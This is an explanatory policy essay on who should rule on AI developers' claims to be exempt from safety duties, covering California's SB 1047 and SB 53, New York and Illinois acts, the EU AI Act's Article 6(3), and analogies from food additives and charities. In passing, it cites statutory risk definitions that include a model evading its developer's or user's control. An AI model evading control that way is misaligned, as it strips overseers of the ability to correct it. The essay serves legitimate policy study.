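# Who Should Decide Whether an AI Developer Is Exempt from Safety Requirements

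## What an exemption is and what has to be decided

Most laws on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) exempt some developers or models, such as companies below a certain size, universities doing research, or models whose makers can show they are harmless. An exemption releases a developer or model from a safety duty that would otherwise apply. To get one, a developer makes a claim that it meets the exemption's conditions, and someone must then determine whether the claim is correct. The decider is the person or body whose ruling on the claim takes legal effect. AI laws and proposals differ widely on who that should be.

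Under self-declaration, the developer's own statement puts the exemption into effect. An early version of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have let a developer determine before training whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". Another arrangement lets outsiders, such as rival companies or researchers, formally object to the developer's claim. A regulator could instead rule on the claim, subject to review by a court, or a private auditor could, if the law made the auditor's finding binding (a binding audit). Where developers are in several countries, a body set up by treaty might have to rule. These arrangements overlap more than they compete, since an objection, for instance, has no effect until somebody rules on it.

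Lawyers often distinguish a rule's scope from its exemptions. A company below a size threshold is "out of scope", while a company above it that obtains a release is "exempt". The difference matters little for the question of who decides, because in both cases the duty does not apply if certain facts hold, and somebody can get those facts wrong or misstate them.

### Five kinds of exemption

The exemptions in current AI law fall into five kinds.

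1. Falling below a size threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, spares developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less most of its duties on catastrophic risk.
2. Exclusion by purpose or release type, such as research, military use or the release of open weights (a model's trained parameters, which anyone may then download). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, leaves out accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.
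3. Rebuttal, in which a model lies above the threshold but its developer shows that it is harmless. The European Union's AI Act lets a developer argue this about a model that would otherwise count as a systemic-risk model, the Act's category for the general-purpose models with the heaviest duties.
4. Waiver for a public reason, in which a duty yields to something that matters more. SB 53 comes near to this, since it gives way wherever it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, though no official grants the release.
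5. Permission to withhold or delay a disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer redact its published documents where that is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

A redaction may hide the evidence an outsider would need to contest one of the other four exemptions, though it seems less serious than they do because the developer still publishes something.

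### The size thresholds in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the size exemption depends on two numbers, the less familiar of which is training compute. A computer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters to improve its outputs. Parameters are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that turn an input into an output. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* likens it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus during a calculation.

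An engineer can estimate the total in two ways. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. The engineer can also multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 100,000 chips reach the same total in about 29 days. The inputs to both calculations come from the developer's own records, though a cloud company that rented out the chips would also know some of them.

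Under all three state acts, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The developer of such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

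A frontier developer's duties depend mostly on its revenue. One below the revenue threshold must publish a short report on each new model, with its release date, intended uses and restrictions, and must report serious incidents. Only a large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its risk assessments, and send the state its assessments of models it uses internally. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that cross both thresholds. The main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation, also apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones face relatively little penalty for failing to meet their duties.

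California's act has applied since January 2026. New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules. Illinois requires large developers to file with the state from the same date and to have a framework from 2028.

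Under all three acts, the developer measures its own compute and revenue, and nobody else has to certify the figures before it treats itself as exempt. The checklist for company lawyers in Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* accordingly begins with working out whether one's own organization qualifies. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement or face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the agency in each state publishes a list of those that have filed. A developer below the threshold files nothing, not even a statement that it is exempt, so nobody can tell from the list whether an absent developer is truly small, has miscounted, or is hiding.

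For revenue, that may be tolerable, because companies keep accounts for other reasons and outside accountants often check them. Compute is harder, because even a numerical threshold depends on a legal choice about what to count. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, pointed out that many companies build on open-weight models whose makers never disclosed the training compute, such as Alibaba's Qwen models. If the original compute counts toward the total, a company that fine-tunes Qwen may not know whether it has crossed the threshold, and neither would the regulator. Counting it could also make Airbnb a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service. Leaving it out would exempt companies that sell products close to the frontier. Curl found the same problem with distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher"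 model and can rival it with far less compute.

It is also unclear whether the threshold still picks out the right models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models could still be above the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models near 10^27. He used that figure to argue that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*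 (2026). Both figures could be right if Sacks meant only the very largest models, but outsiders mostly have to rely on estimates.

If Anthropic's figure is right, the size exemption now covers some very capable models. Under the state acts, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations needs no transparency report, however large the company behind it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) counted a handful of models above that threshold in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. That growth would bring more developers under the requirement, but a model that reaches the frontier with less compute would still be exempt.

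Each year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which developers the state's frontier AI law covers. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the review must consider, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether others can verify the answer. The department can only recommend changes. Earlier drafts gave the Attorney General power to rewrite the definitions, but the final act leaves that to the Legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still count the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions California faces in implementing the act.

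A more drastic remedy, proposed in another Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), is to regulate the large companies that build the most powerful systems instead of measuring models. The paper's rationale is that criteria based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly and would be hard for a regulator to update. Regulating companies would make the claim easier to check, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk.

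### What the decider has to know

Compute and revenue can be measured. Once the law defines what to count, two honest people with the same records should reach the same answer, so who does the measuring matters less than whether they have access to the records. A developer could do it, provided someone else is allowed to check the records afterwards.

A rebuttal, by contrast, is a forecast of what a model can do in the hands of anyone who might obtain it, including people who will fine-tune it or connect it to tools that its testers never tried. Tests reveal only the capabilities that testers managed to draw out. If they found nothing dangerous, the capability may be absent, or the testers may not have tried hard enough, and competent people can disagree about which. The developer usually knows most about the model and also gains most from a favourable answer. If a claim is accepted although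 its conditions were not met, the exemption is wrongful, and much of the resulting harm falls on strangers. These are reasons to choose a decider with technical skill and no stake in the result, but such people are hard to find outside the companies.

Other claims to an exemption depend on the model's purpose. New York's research exclusion applies "to the extent" that a university engages in academic research, so a model could be covered while a laboratory studies it but lose the exclusion once the university licenses it to a business. All three state acts also leave risks from the lawful activity of the federal government out of their definition of catastrophic risk, so who is using the model, and for what, matters there too. Because purposes change, a ruling made at release can be wrong a year later even if nobody lied. Whoever decides these claims therefore needs some information about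 how people use the model after release.

Finally, some claims require weighing benefit against risk. Suppose a developer wants to withhold the details of a safety test because they would help an attacker. Publishing them might also let other scientists discover that the test was poor. An expert can estimate both effects, but expertise does not settle how much weight each should get. That choice naturally belongs to someone who answers to the public for it, and a testing firm has no special standing to make it.

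The five kinds of exemption do not correspond exactly to these claims. Whether a developer has released a model's weights is a matter of fact, though the law may treat it alongside purposes. A redaction can depend on a fact, such as whether the information is a trade secret, or on weighing competing considerations. Even a threshold can require judgment. Mondaq notes that a recent federal executive order, which sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models, gives no compute figure and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models it covers.

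Giving each claim its own decider would cost more than having one decider for all of them, and it would tempt a developer with a choice of exemptions to frame its claim for the most lenient decider. But if a legislature picks a single decider for everything, that decider will be poorly suited to some of the work.

### The powers that deciding covers

Deciding whether a developer is exempt also involves several powers, which a law can give to different people. Someone claims the exemption, and someone may check the claim by reading records or testing the model. Others may have a right to object. Someone rules on the claim, someone else may review the ruling, and someone may withdraw the exemption when circumstances change.

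SB 53's incident reporting rules offer a small example, letting a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's. The Office of Emergency Services, a state agency, first designates a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. The developer then declares that it intends to use that standard, and needs no approval. It counts as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it has violated the state act, and the Attorney General may sue if it is a large developer. The agency must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. The agency therefore decides whether the standard qualifies, the developer decides whether to use it, and a court may eventually decide whether the developer met it. The act gives outsiders no formal way to object at any stage.

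The powers over redactions are more lopsided. The developer identifies what is secret and, in practice, also decides whether it qualifies. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. In California and Illinois, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, and New York and Illinois both disclaim any private right to sue over a violation. Illinois adds an outside auditor who may see the unredacted documents, but the audit clause entitles the state agency only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so the auditor may know more than the officials who could act on the findings.

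So the label on an arrangement is a poor guide to how strict it is. If inspectors can open a developer's records and cancel its exemption at once, self-declaration may restrain the developer more than a regulator's one-time decision based on the developer's own paperwork.

### An invented case

Suppose a fictional company called Harrow had revenue of $800 million last year and has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the state threshold. Harrow claims that the model cannot materially help anyone build a weapon, and that the safety duties should therefore not apply to it.

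Nobody disputes the compute or the revenue. Harrow's claim is a rebuttal, and to judge it the decider must forecast what the model can do. Harrow could not make this claim in California, New York or Illinois, because none of the three acts lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold is harmless. Harrow could report that it had found no dangerous capability, but it would still have to make the assessments and publish them.

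Even if a law allowed the argument, Harrow's claim could be true and still not be enough for an exemption. The state acts define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harrow's claim covers only weapons. A model that can't give useful information about nerve agents might still break into a hospital's computers. The word "materially" also matters, because the acts disregard information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. Harrow could concede that the model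 discusses pathogens and argue that a library offers much the same information.

Harrow holds the test results, the training data and the staff who understand both. Anyone who checks the claim must either test the model themselves or rely on Harrow's account of its own tests. A biologist who doubted the claim might see only redacted documents. The decider may have to rule while customers are already using the model, and a court may later have to review the ruling. Months after that, a researcher might find that a little fine-tuning gives the model the knowledge Harrow said it lacked. Someone would then need the power to withdraw the exemption, but if Harrow had already released the weights, withdrawing it would not remove the copies people had downloaded.

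## When the developer decides for itself

Self-declaration is easy to confuse with a self-assessment that an authority must approve, since both may require the developer to run tests, fill in a form and swear that the answers are true. Under self-declaration, the developer is exempt even if nobody at the authority ever reads the form. Where the law requires approval, the duty continues to bind the developer until an official approves the exemption, and the self-assessment is only evidence for that decision.

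An authority may review a self-declared exemption later, but it first has to notice the case and then obtain the records, usually when the product is already on sale.

### California's limited duty exemption

The clearest attempt to apply self-declaration to advanced AI models was in SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53. The version amended on June 5, 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to protect the models against theft, be able to shut them down, and write and follow a safety protocol. The "limited duty exemption" would have released a developer from most of these requirements if the developer could give reasonable assurance that its model did not have a "hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one, even after other people modified it. A hazardous capability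 was one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as an attack with a mass-casualty weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

A developer that wanted the exemption before training would have gone through these steps:

1. It consulted the relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, a federal agency) and from a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, along with the best practices of its industry.
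2. It compared the planned model with an existing one. The planned model qualified if its general capability would be no greater than that of a model below the threshold that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or that of another model that already had the exemption.
3. It sent the Frontier Model Division a certification, under penalty of perjury, that gave the basis for its conclusion.
4. It trained the model without waiting for anyone's approval.
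5. If it then found that it had been wrong, the law would still treat it as compliant, provided that the error was in good faith, that it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training, and that it stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

The comparison in the second step was a substitute for testing, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Engineers can predict fairly well how a model's average performance will improve with more compute, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular skill will appear. The comparison also allowed errors to spread. If one developer missed a dangerous skill in its exempt model, a second developer could claim an exemption by pointing to that model, and a third by pointing to the second developer's model. It is unclear how many companies would have used the procedure, because few would spend over $100 million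 on a model they expected to be no more capable than an existing harmless one.

The fictional company Harrow would have had trouble with this procedure, because it could not have tested the finished model before training. Its claim that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon rests on those tests.

The bill let developers like Harrow claim the exemption after training. A developer that had not already claimed it had to test the finished model and determine whether the exemption applied. The developer had up to 30 days after putting the model into wide use to certify its conclusion to the Frontier Model Division, so even on this route the office might have learned of the claim only after the public had the model.

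Under the bill, an exemption was "unreasonable", and gave no protection, if the developer reached the wrong conclusion because it had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model had identified it, or if NIST, the Frontier Model Division or a testing organization they cited had. That gave developers a reason to follow each other's findings. It did little about dangers that nobody had yet identified, which are probably more worrying for a new kind of model. The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed certifications every year and advised the Attorney General on possible violations, but developers did not need its approval to be exempt.

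An analysis dated June 18, 2024, from the California State Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection set out amendments that abolished the exemption, partly because of when developers had to claim it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to learn whether it was harmless but had to decide the matter before training. A developer without the exemption could still train its model if it met the safety duties, and could claim the exemption afterwards, so the Chamber overstated the problem when it added that this would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether. But its narrower complaint was sound, and the committee agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model before it exists.

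The committee's other reason would have applied even if every developer could test first. SB 1047 was based on the assumption that models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky, so the committee saw little sense in exempting some of them completely. But the committee conceded in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, which weakens this argument. It dealt with that possibility by allowing the Frontier Model Division to change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. A public body could then exempt a whole class of models based on evidence about the class, without letting developers exempt their own.

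The amendments replaced the exemption with a requirement that every developer of a covered model set up a governance program and carry out a basic risk assessment, with outside audits starting in 2028. The developer would still have judged its own model, but a favorable judgment would no longer have freed it from the duty to keep assessing the model.

The committee also found an unintended exemption. The bill exempted "derivative" models from most of its requirements, but its definition of a derivative included an unmodified copy. A developer could have trained a model, copied it onto other hardware, and treated the copy as exempt. A drafting error like this can do a lot of damage when developers apply the definitions themselves, because no official is there to stop them from choosing the most convenient reading.

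Both houses passed the amended bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The bill no longer included the limited duty exemption, so his veto was not a judgment on whether developers should be able to declare themselves exempt.

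### The European Union's exemption for listed uses

The EU's AI Act uses self-declaration much more widely, for AI systems built for sensitive purposes. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and migration. A system intended for one of those uses normally counts as "high-risk" and is subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. This category is based on a system's purpose and is separate from the systemic-risk category for general-purpose models. The Act calls the company that develops a system, or has it developed, the provider.

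Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a power to "self-declare". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured text into structured data.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a finished document.
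- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A school might use such a system to check whether a teacher's grades were consistent.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that somebody else will make, such as translating or indexing the documents in a file.

A system cannot qualify under any of these conditions if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, health or reliability. A program that sorts job applications into folders by date might qualify for the exemption, but one that scores the applicants would be high-risk whatever the provider thought of its effects. This rule replaces the provider's most contentious judgments with a relatively easy question, whether the system profiles people.

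The provider can influence a system's classification before it applies the four conditions, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its own instructions and sales materials. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this influence. A provider could not avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. It also could not avoid the category merely by requiring a person to take part in each decision. Human involvement would matter only as evidence that the system's own task is, for example, preparatory.

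The European Commission's draft guidelines also address providers that split one system into several. Suppose a hiring tool has one module that extracts facts from applications, another that compares them with the job description, and a third that drafts a recommendation. The first module might meet a condition for exemption on its own. But if the modules work together to influence who gets the job, the draft treats them as a single high-risk system. It applies the same rule to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) that coordinate with each other. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

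A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before it puts the system on the market and show them to any authority that asks. The authority can then overturn the classification. The Act as adopted in 2024 also required the provider to register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that requirement in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, arguing that it was a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advise on and enforce EU privacy law, objected in January 2026 that the change would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim an exemption they were not entitled to.

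The Commission assumed that providers' claims are mostly correct. If they are, keeping a register of harmless systems takes some effort and achieves little. But a system is exempt only because its provider judged it to be, and without a register the authorities would have no list of those judgments to check.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, keeps the register but shortens the entries. Under recital 22, registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, but it no longer has to summarize why it thinks the system meets that condition or name the member states where the system is available. A rejected job applicant who consulted the database could therefore learn that the provider considers its hiring tool preparatory,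 but not why. The reasons stay in the provider's files until an authority requests them. This saves the provider perhaps a paragraph of writing, but it removes the part of the entry that an outsider would most need to spot a bad claim.

It will be some time before anyone can say how well the exemption works. The same regulation delayed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, so a provider that launches early may not need an exemption for a while. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) cautioned that a later redesign would bring such a system within scope. The classification guidelines are also late. The Act required the Commission to issue them by February 2, 2026. The Commission published a draft on May 19 and closed the consultation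 in July, but on November 20 Legal 500 reported that it had not adopted a final version. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Food ingredients, charities and research ethics

Other fields have used self-declaration for long enough to produce some evidence. In the United States, a company that wants to add a new substance to food normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 1958 law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe for their intended use. The company may decide for itself that its substance qualifies and start selling it. It can notify the FDA and wait for a letter saying the agency has no questions, but it does not have to.

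*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner et al., 2013) examined who made the safety assessments in all 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the assessment in 22.4 percent of cases, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer did so in another 13.3 percent. In the other 64.3 percent, the assessment came from an expert panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultant. None came from a standing panel chosen by an independent party. Many of the expert panels also shared members. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and more than three quarters of the panels included at least one of the ten experts who served most often.

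The study measured conflicts of interest, not harm, and a company's employee can still reach the right answer, so it does not show how many of the substances were unsafe. It also covered only the decisions that companies chose to report, which were presumably among the better ones. In *Generally Recognized as Secret* (2014), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, searched trade publications and company websites for unreported decisions. It identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that seemed to be on the market because of undisclosed safety decisions. It also found that when companies did notify the FDA, the agency rejected or the company withdrew about one notice in five. Withdrawing a notice did not by itself require the company to stop selling the substance.

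Tara flour, a food ingredient, shows how a mistaken claim to an exemption can come to light. In 2022 the company Daily Harvest recalled a lentil dish containing the flour after roughly 400 reports of illness, some involving abnormal liver function. The FDA found no evidence that the flour had caused the illnesses, but it examined the ingredient only because of them. In 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not meet the standard for the exemption and was an unapproved additive.

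In March 2025 US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore rules that would stop companies from deciding for themselves that their ingredients are safe. Later that year the agency's regulatory agenda listed a proposed rule that would require companies to notify it of these decisions. Companies still wouldn't need the FDA's approval, but the agency would know which decisions they had made.

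Food companies and AI developers have similar incentives, since both judge the safety of their own products before selling them. The comparison is weaker on the science, because food safety law requires the key evidence to be generally available to experts, and toxicologists have settled methods for obtaining it. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish, and there is no agreed test for most of the dangers at issue.

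For small charities, there is something closer to an error rate. In 2014 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), faced with a backlog of more than 60,000 applications for tax-exempt status, introduced a short application, Form 1023-EZ. An organization that expects receipts of no more than $50,000 a year and has assets of no more than $250,000 can use it to attest, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the legal requirements. It does not have to send in its founding documents. The IRS still issues a formal approval, so this is not strictly self-declaration, but in most cases the IRS relies only on the applicant's word.

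The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, checked the results in 2015. It drew a representative sample of 408 approved organizations from 20 states that post articles of incorporation online, and found that the articles of 149 of them, or 37 percent, lacked clauses the law requires. In later samples, the rate was between 26 and 46 percent. The IRS had also selected a random group of applications to review more closely before approval. When it asked those applicants for documents or further information, it approved about 77 percent, compared with about 95 percent of short-form applications overall.

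Many of these were probably honest mistakes. The usual defect was a missing clause about the organization's purposes, or about what would happen to its assets if it closed, which a volunteer with no lawyer could easily overlook. But some were dishonest. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the IRS had approved 76 fake charities that shared a single mailing address. AI developers have lawyers, so they should make fewer careless errors than a local sports club. But a third of the charities gave a wrong answer even though they could have checked it in a few minutes by reading a document they already had.

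US research ethics rules exempt many low-risk studies, such as anonymous surveys, from full review by an ethics board. The rules mostly don't specify who decides whether a study is exempt, but the federal Office for Human Research Protections recommends that researchers not decide this themselves, because of the conflict of interest. In 2015 federal agencies proposed a compromise in which researchers would enter facts about a study into an online tool and could rely on its decision if those facts were accurate. The agencies dropped the proposal from the final rule in 2017, after commenters complained that they couldn't evaluate a tool that didn't yet exist.

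Separating the facts from the conclusion may still be useful for AI size thresholds, where a published formula could use a developer's reported compute and revenue to determine whether it is exempt. It would not work for a claim like Harrow's, which is a forecast and cannot be entered on a form as a fact.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

AI developers also exempt themselves from their own rules. Several have published safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if they find any. Some of these frameworks let the developer relax a safeguard if a competitor does not match it.

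OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic could similarly lower its safeguards if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind included no such explicit clause in its February 2025 framework, but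 it argued that one company's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field does not adopt them.

The case for such clauses is reasonable. If a dangerous model is already available to anyone, a competitor that withholds a similar one loses customers and may prevent very little harm. This argument is strongest for misuse, where an attacker needs only one model and will choose the least protected. It is weak for accidents, because if two companies each run a model that might escape their control, the second model adds its own risk, however careless the first company was.

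The bigger difficulty is that the developer itself decides whether the condition holds. It knows its own model well but has limited information about a competitor's unreleased safeguards or private test results, and it gains commercially if it concludes that the competitor has fallen short. The clauses can also trigger one another. Once one company has lowered its safeguards in response to a second, a third may cite both as grounds for lowering its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor was meant to prevent such a race, but two companies cannot both be more protective than each other. If each believes its own safeguards are stronger, both may think they are entitled to relax them.

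Frameworks used to be voluntary, and a company that departed from its own risked only its reputation. Under SB 53, California can now penalize a large frontier developer that fails to follow its published framework. But a developer that invokes a competitor clause in its framework can argue that it is still following the framework. The clause would then let the developer exempt itself from a legal duty under terms it both wrote and applied. A general clause would make that argument easier, though a developer that instead rewrites its framework must publish the change and its justification within 30 days.

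### Testing the argument for self-declaration

The argument for letting developers decide is that a developer knows more about its model than anyone else, can decide sooner than an outside body could, and has a reason to be honest because it faces penalties if it lies. Self-declaration should therefore produce accurate decisions at the lowest cost. The argument also assumes that a developer trying to be honest will judge its own evidence fairly.

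The claim about knowledge is true of a model that the developer has trained and tested itself. The developer knows what data it used, which tests it ran and which of them it left out of the published report. It knows much less about what other people will do to the model afterwards. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, OpenAI stated that its models begin to behave differently after further training on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 was originally trained on about 13 trillion tokens, if leaked figures are right, so a customer could change its behavior with about one 65-millionth as much data. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot foresee all such changes.

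The person who makes the claim is not always an AI expert. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that a company can become a provider under the AI Act by building an agent that sifts job applications, even if it developed none of the underlying technology. Such a company might have to judge whether its agent meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), and it may understand the system less well than the firm that sold it the model. The charities in the Taxpayer Advocate's sample, by contrast, had access to all the relevant facts but misunderstood the rule.

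Self-declaration is faster, and delays elsewhere in the EU's system show how much that can matter. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules partly because member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, records that the bodies writing the technical standards also missed two deadlines and had published only one of the high-risk standards by that month. If every provider of a listed system had needed an official's approval, many harmless products might have been held up because the office responsible for approving them did not exist.

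But the argument from speed is weakest for the models that people worry about most, because mistakes about them are the hardest to undo. If the IRS wrongly approves a charity, it can revoke the status and collect the tax. If a provider wrongly exempts a hiring tool, an authority can order the provider to comply, though applicants the tool has already rejected may never find out. No one can recall a model whose weights are already public, so SB 1047's good-faith rule, which required the developer to stop operating the model, would have done little in that case.

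A penalty deters a false claim only if p × F > G, where p is the probability that someone detects the falsehood and proves it, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the developer gains from being exempt. Under SB 1047 as amended in June 2024, the civil penalty for a first violation was at most 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, F was thus at most $10 million. If a developer expected one false claim in ten to be detected and proved, the expected penalty would be at most $1 million, and lying would be profitable whenever the exemption saved more than that. The actual risk would have been greater, since a court could also award damages and the person who signed could go to prison for perjury. Even so, detection seems to matter as much as the size of the fine. The dispute over the EU register was therefore important,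 because p is close to zero for a claim that no authority knows about.

Detection is not enough either, because perjury requires that a person knowingly state something false. Anyone can check a charity's sworn statement that its articles contain a particular clause, but a developer that swears it has reasonable assurance about a future model is expressing a degree of confidence. If the model later proves dangerous, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer did not believe what it signed, and there may be no internal email that shows this. SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. That would have raised the chance of catching a deliberate lie but done nothing about sincere mistakes. Threats of punishment did not prevent sincere mistakes on the tax form, which applicants also signed under penalty of perjury.

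The food-additive study is the most relevant evidence for the remaining premise, which is about fair judgment. Most of the companies in that study convened panels of qualified scientists rather than just asking an employee to sign off, and those scientists may well have believed their conclusions. But the companies chose the scientists, and one who often found ingredients unsafe would have been unlikely to be invited onto 128 panels. A developer that has spent $100 million on a model and has customers waiting is in much the same position when it decides which tests to run and when to stop testing. Its position may be even worse, because an outsider cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model without the developer's permission, whereas a skeptical toxicologist can repeat a feeding study.

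## What must be proved, by whom, and what applies meanwhile

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be for the decision-maker to accept a claim. In American courts, most civil plaintiffs must show that their case is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

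The standard of proof can matter more than who decides. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that Harrow's model could help someone build a weapon at 3 percent, and a private auditor puts it at 8 percent. If the law requires only that the model more likely than not couldn't help, both would grant the exemption. If it requires 99 percent confidence, both would refuse. Independence still matters, because a biased decision-maker could adjust its estimate to get the result it wanted.

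The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If Harrow has run no biological tests, it will probably win if a regulator must prove that the model is dangerous, but it will lose if it must prove that the model is harmless. So a developer that bears the burden has a reason to test its model, while one that doesn't may prefer not to know whether its model is dangerous.

### How laws word the standard

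Under SB 1047, developers could declare for themselves that a model qualified for the limited duty exemption, and the June 2024 amendments changed the standard for doing so. Before then, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The California Legislature replaced this with a duty to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not and would not. Under the old wording, a critic could defeat a claim by describing a possibility that the developer had not excluded. The new wording concerned the developer's overall confidence, which did not have to reach "full certainty or practical certainty". The bill gave no figure for the confidence required and still called for a margin for safety, so it is hard to say how much easier the test became.

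The same amendments also changed what the developer had to prove. A capability was now hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". The baseline for this comparison therefore seems to have included models that were already exempt. If each exempt model gave slightly more help with a pathogen than the last, each increase might be too small to count as significant, even if the total increase was significant.

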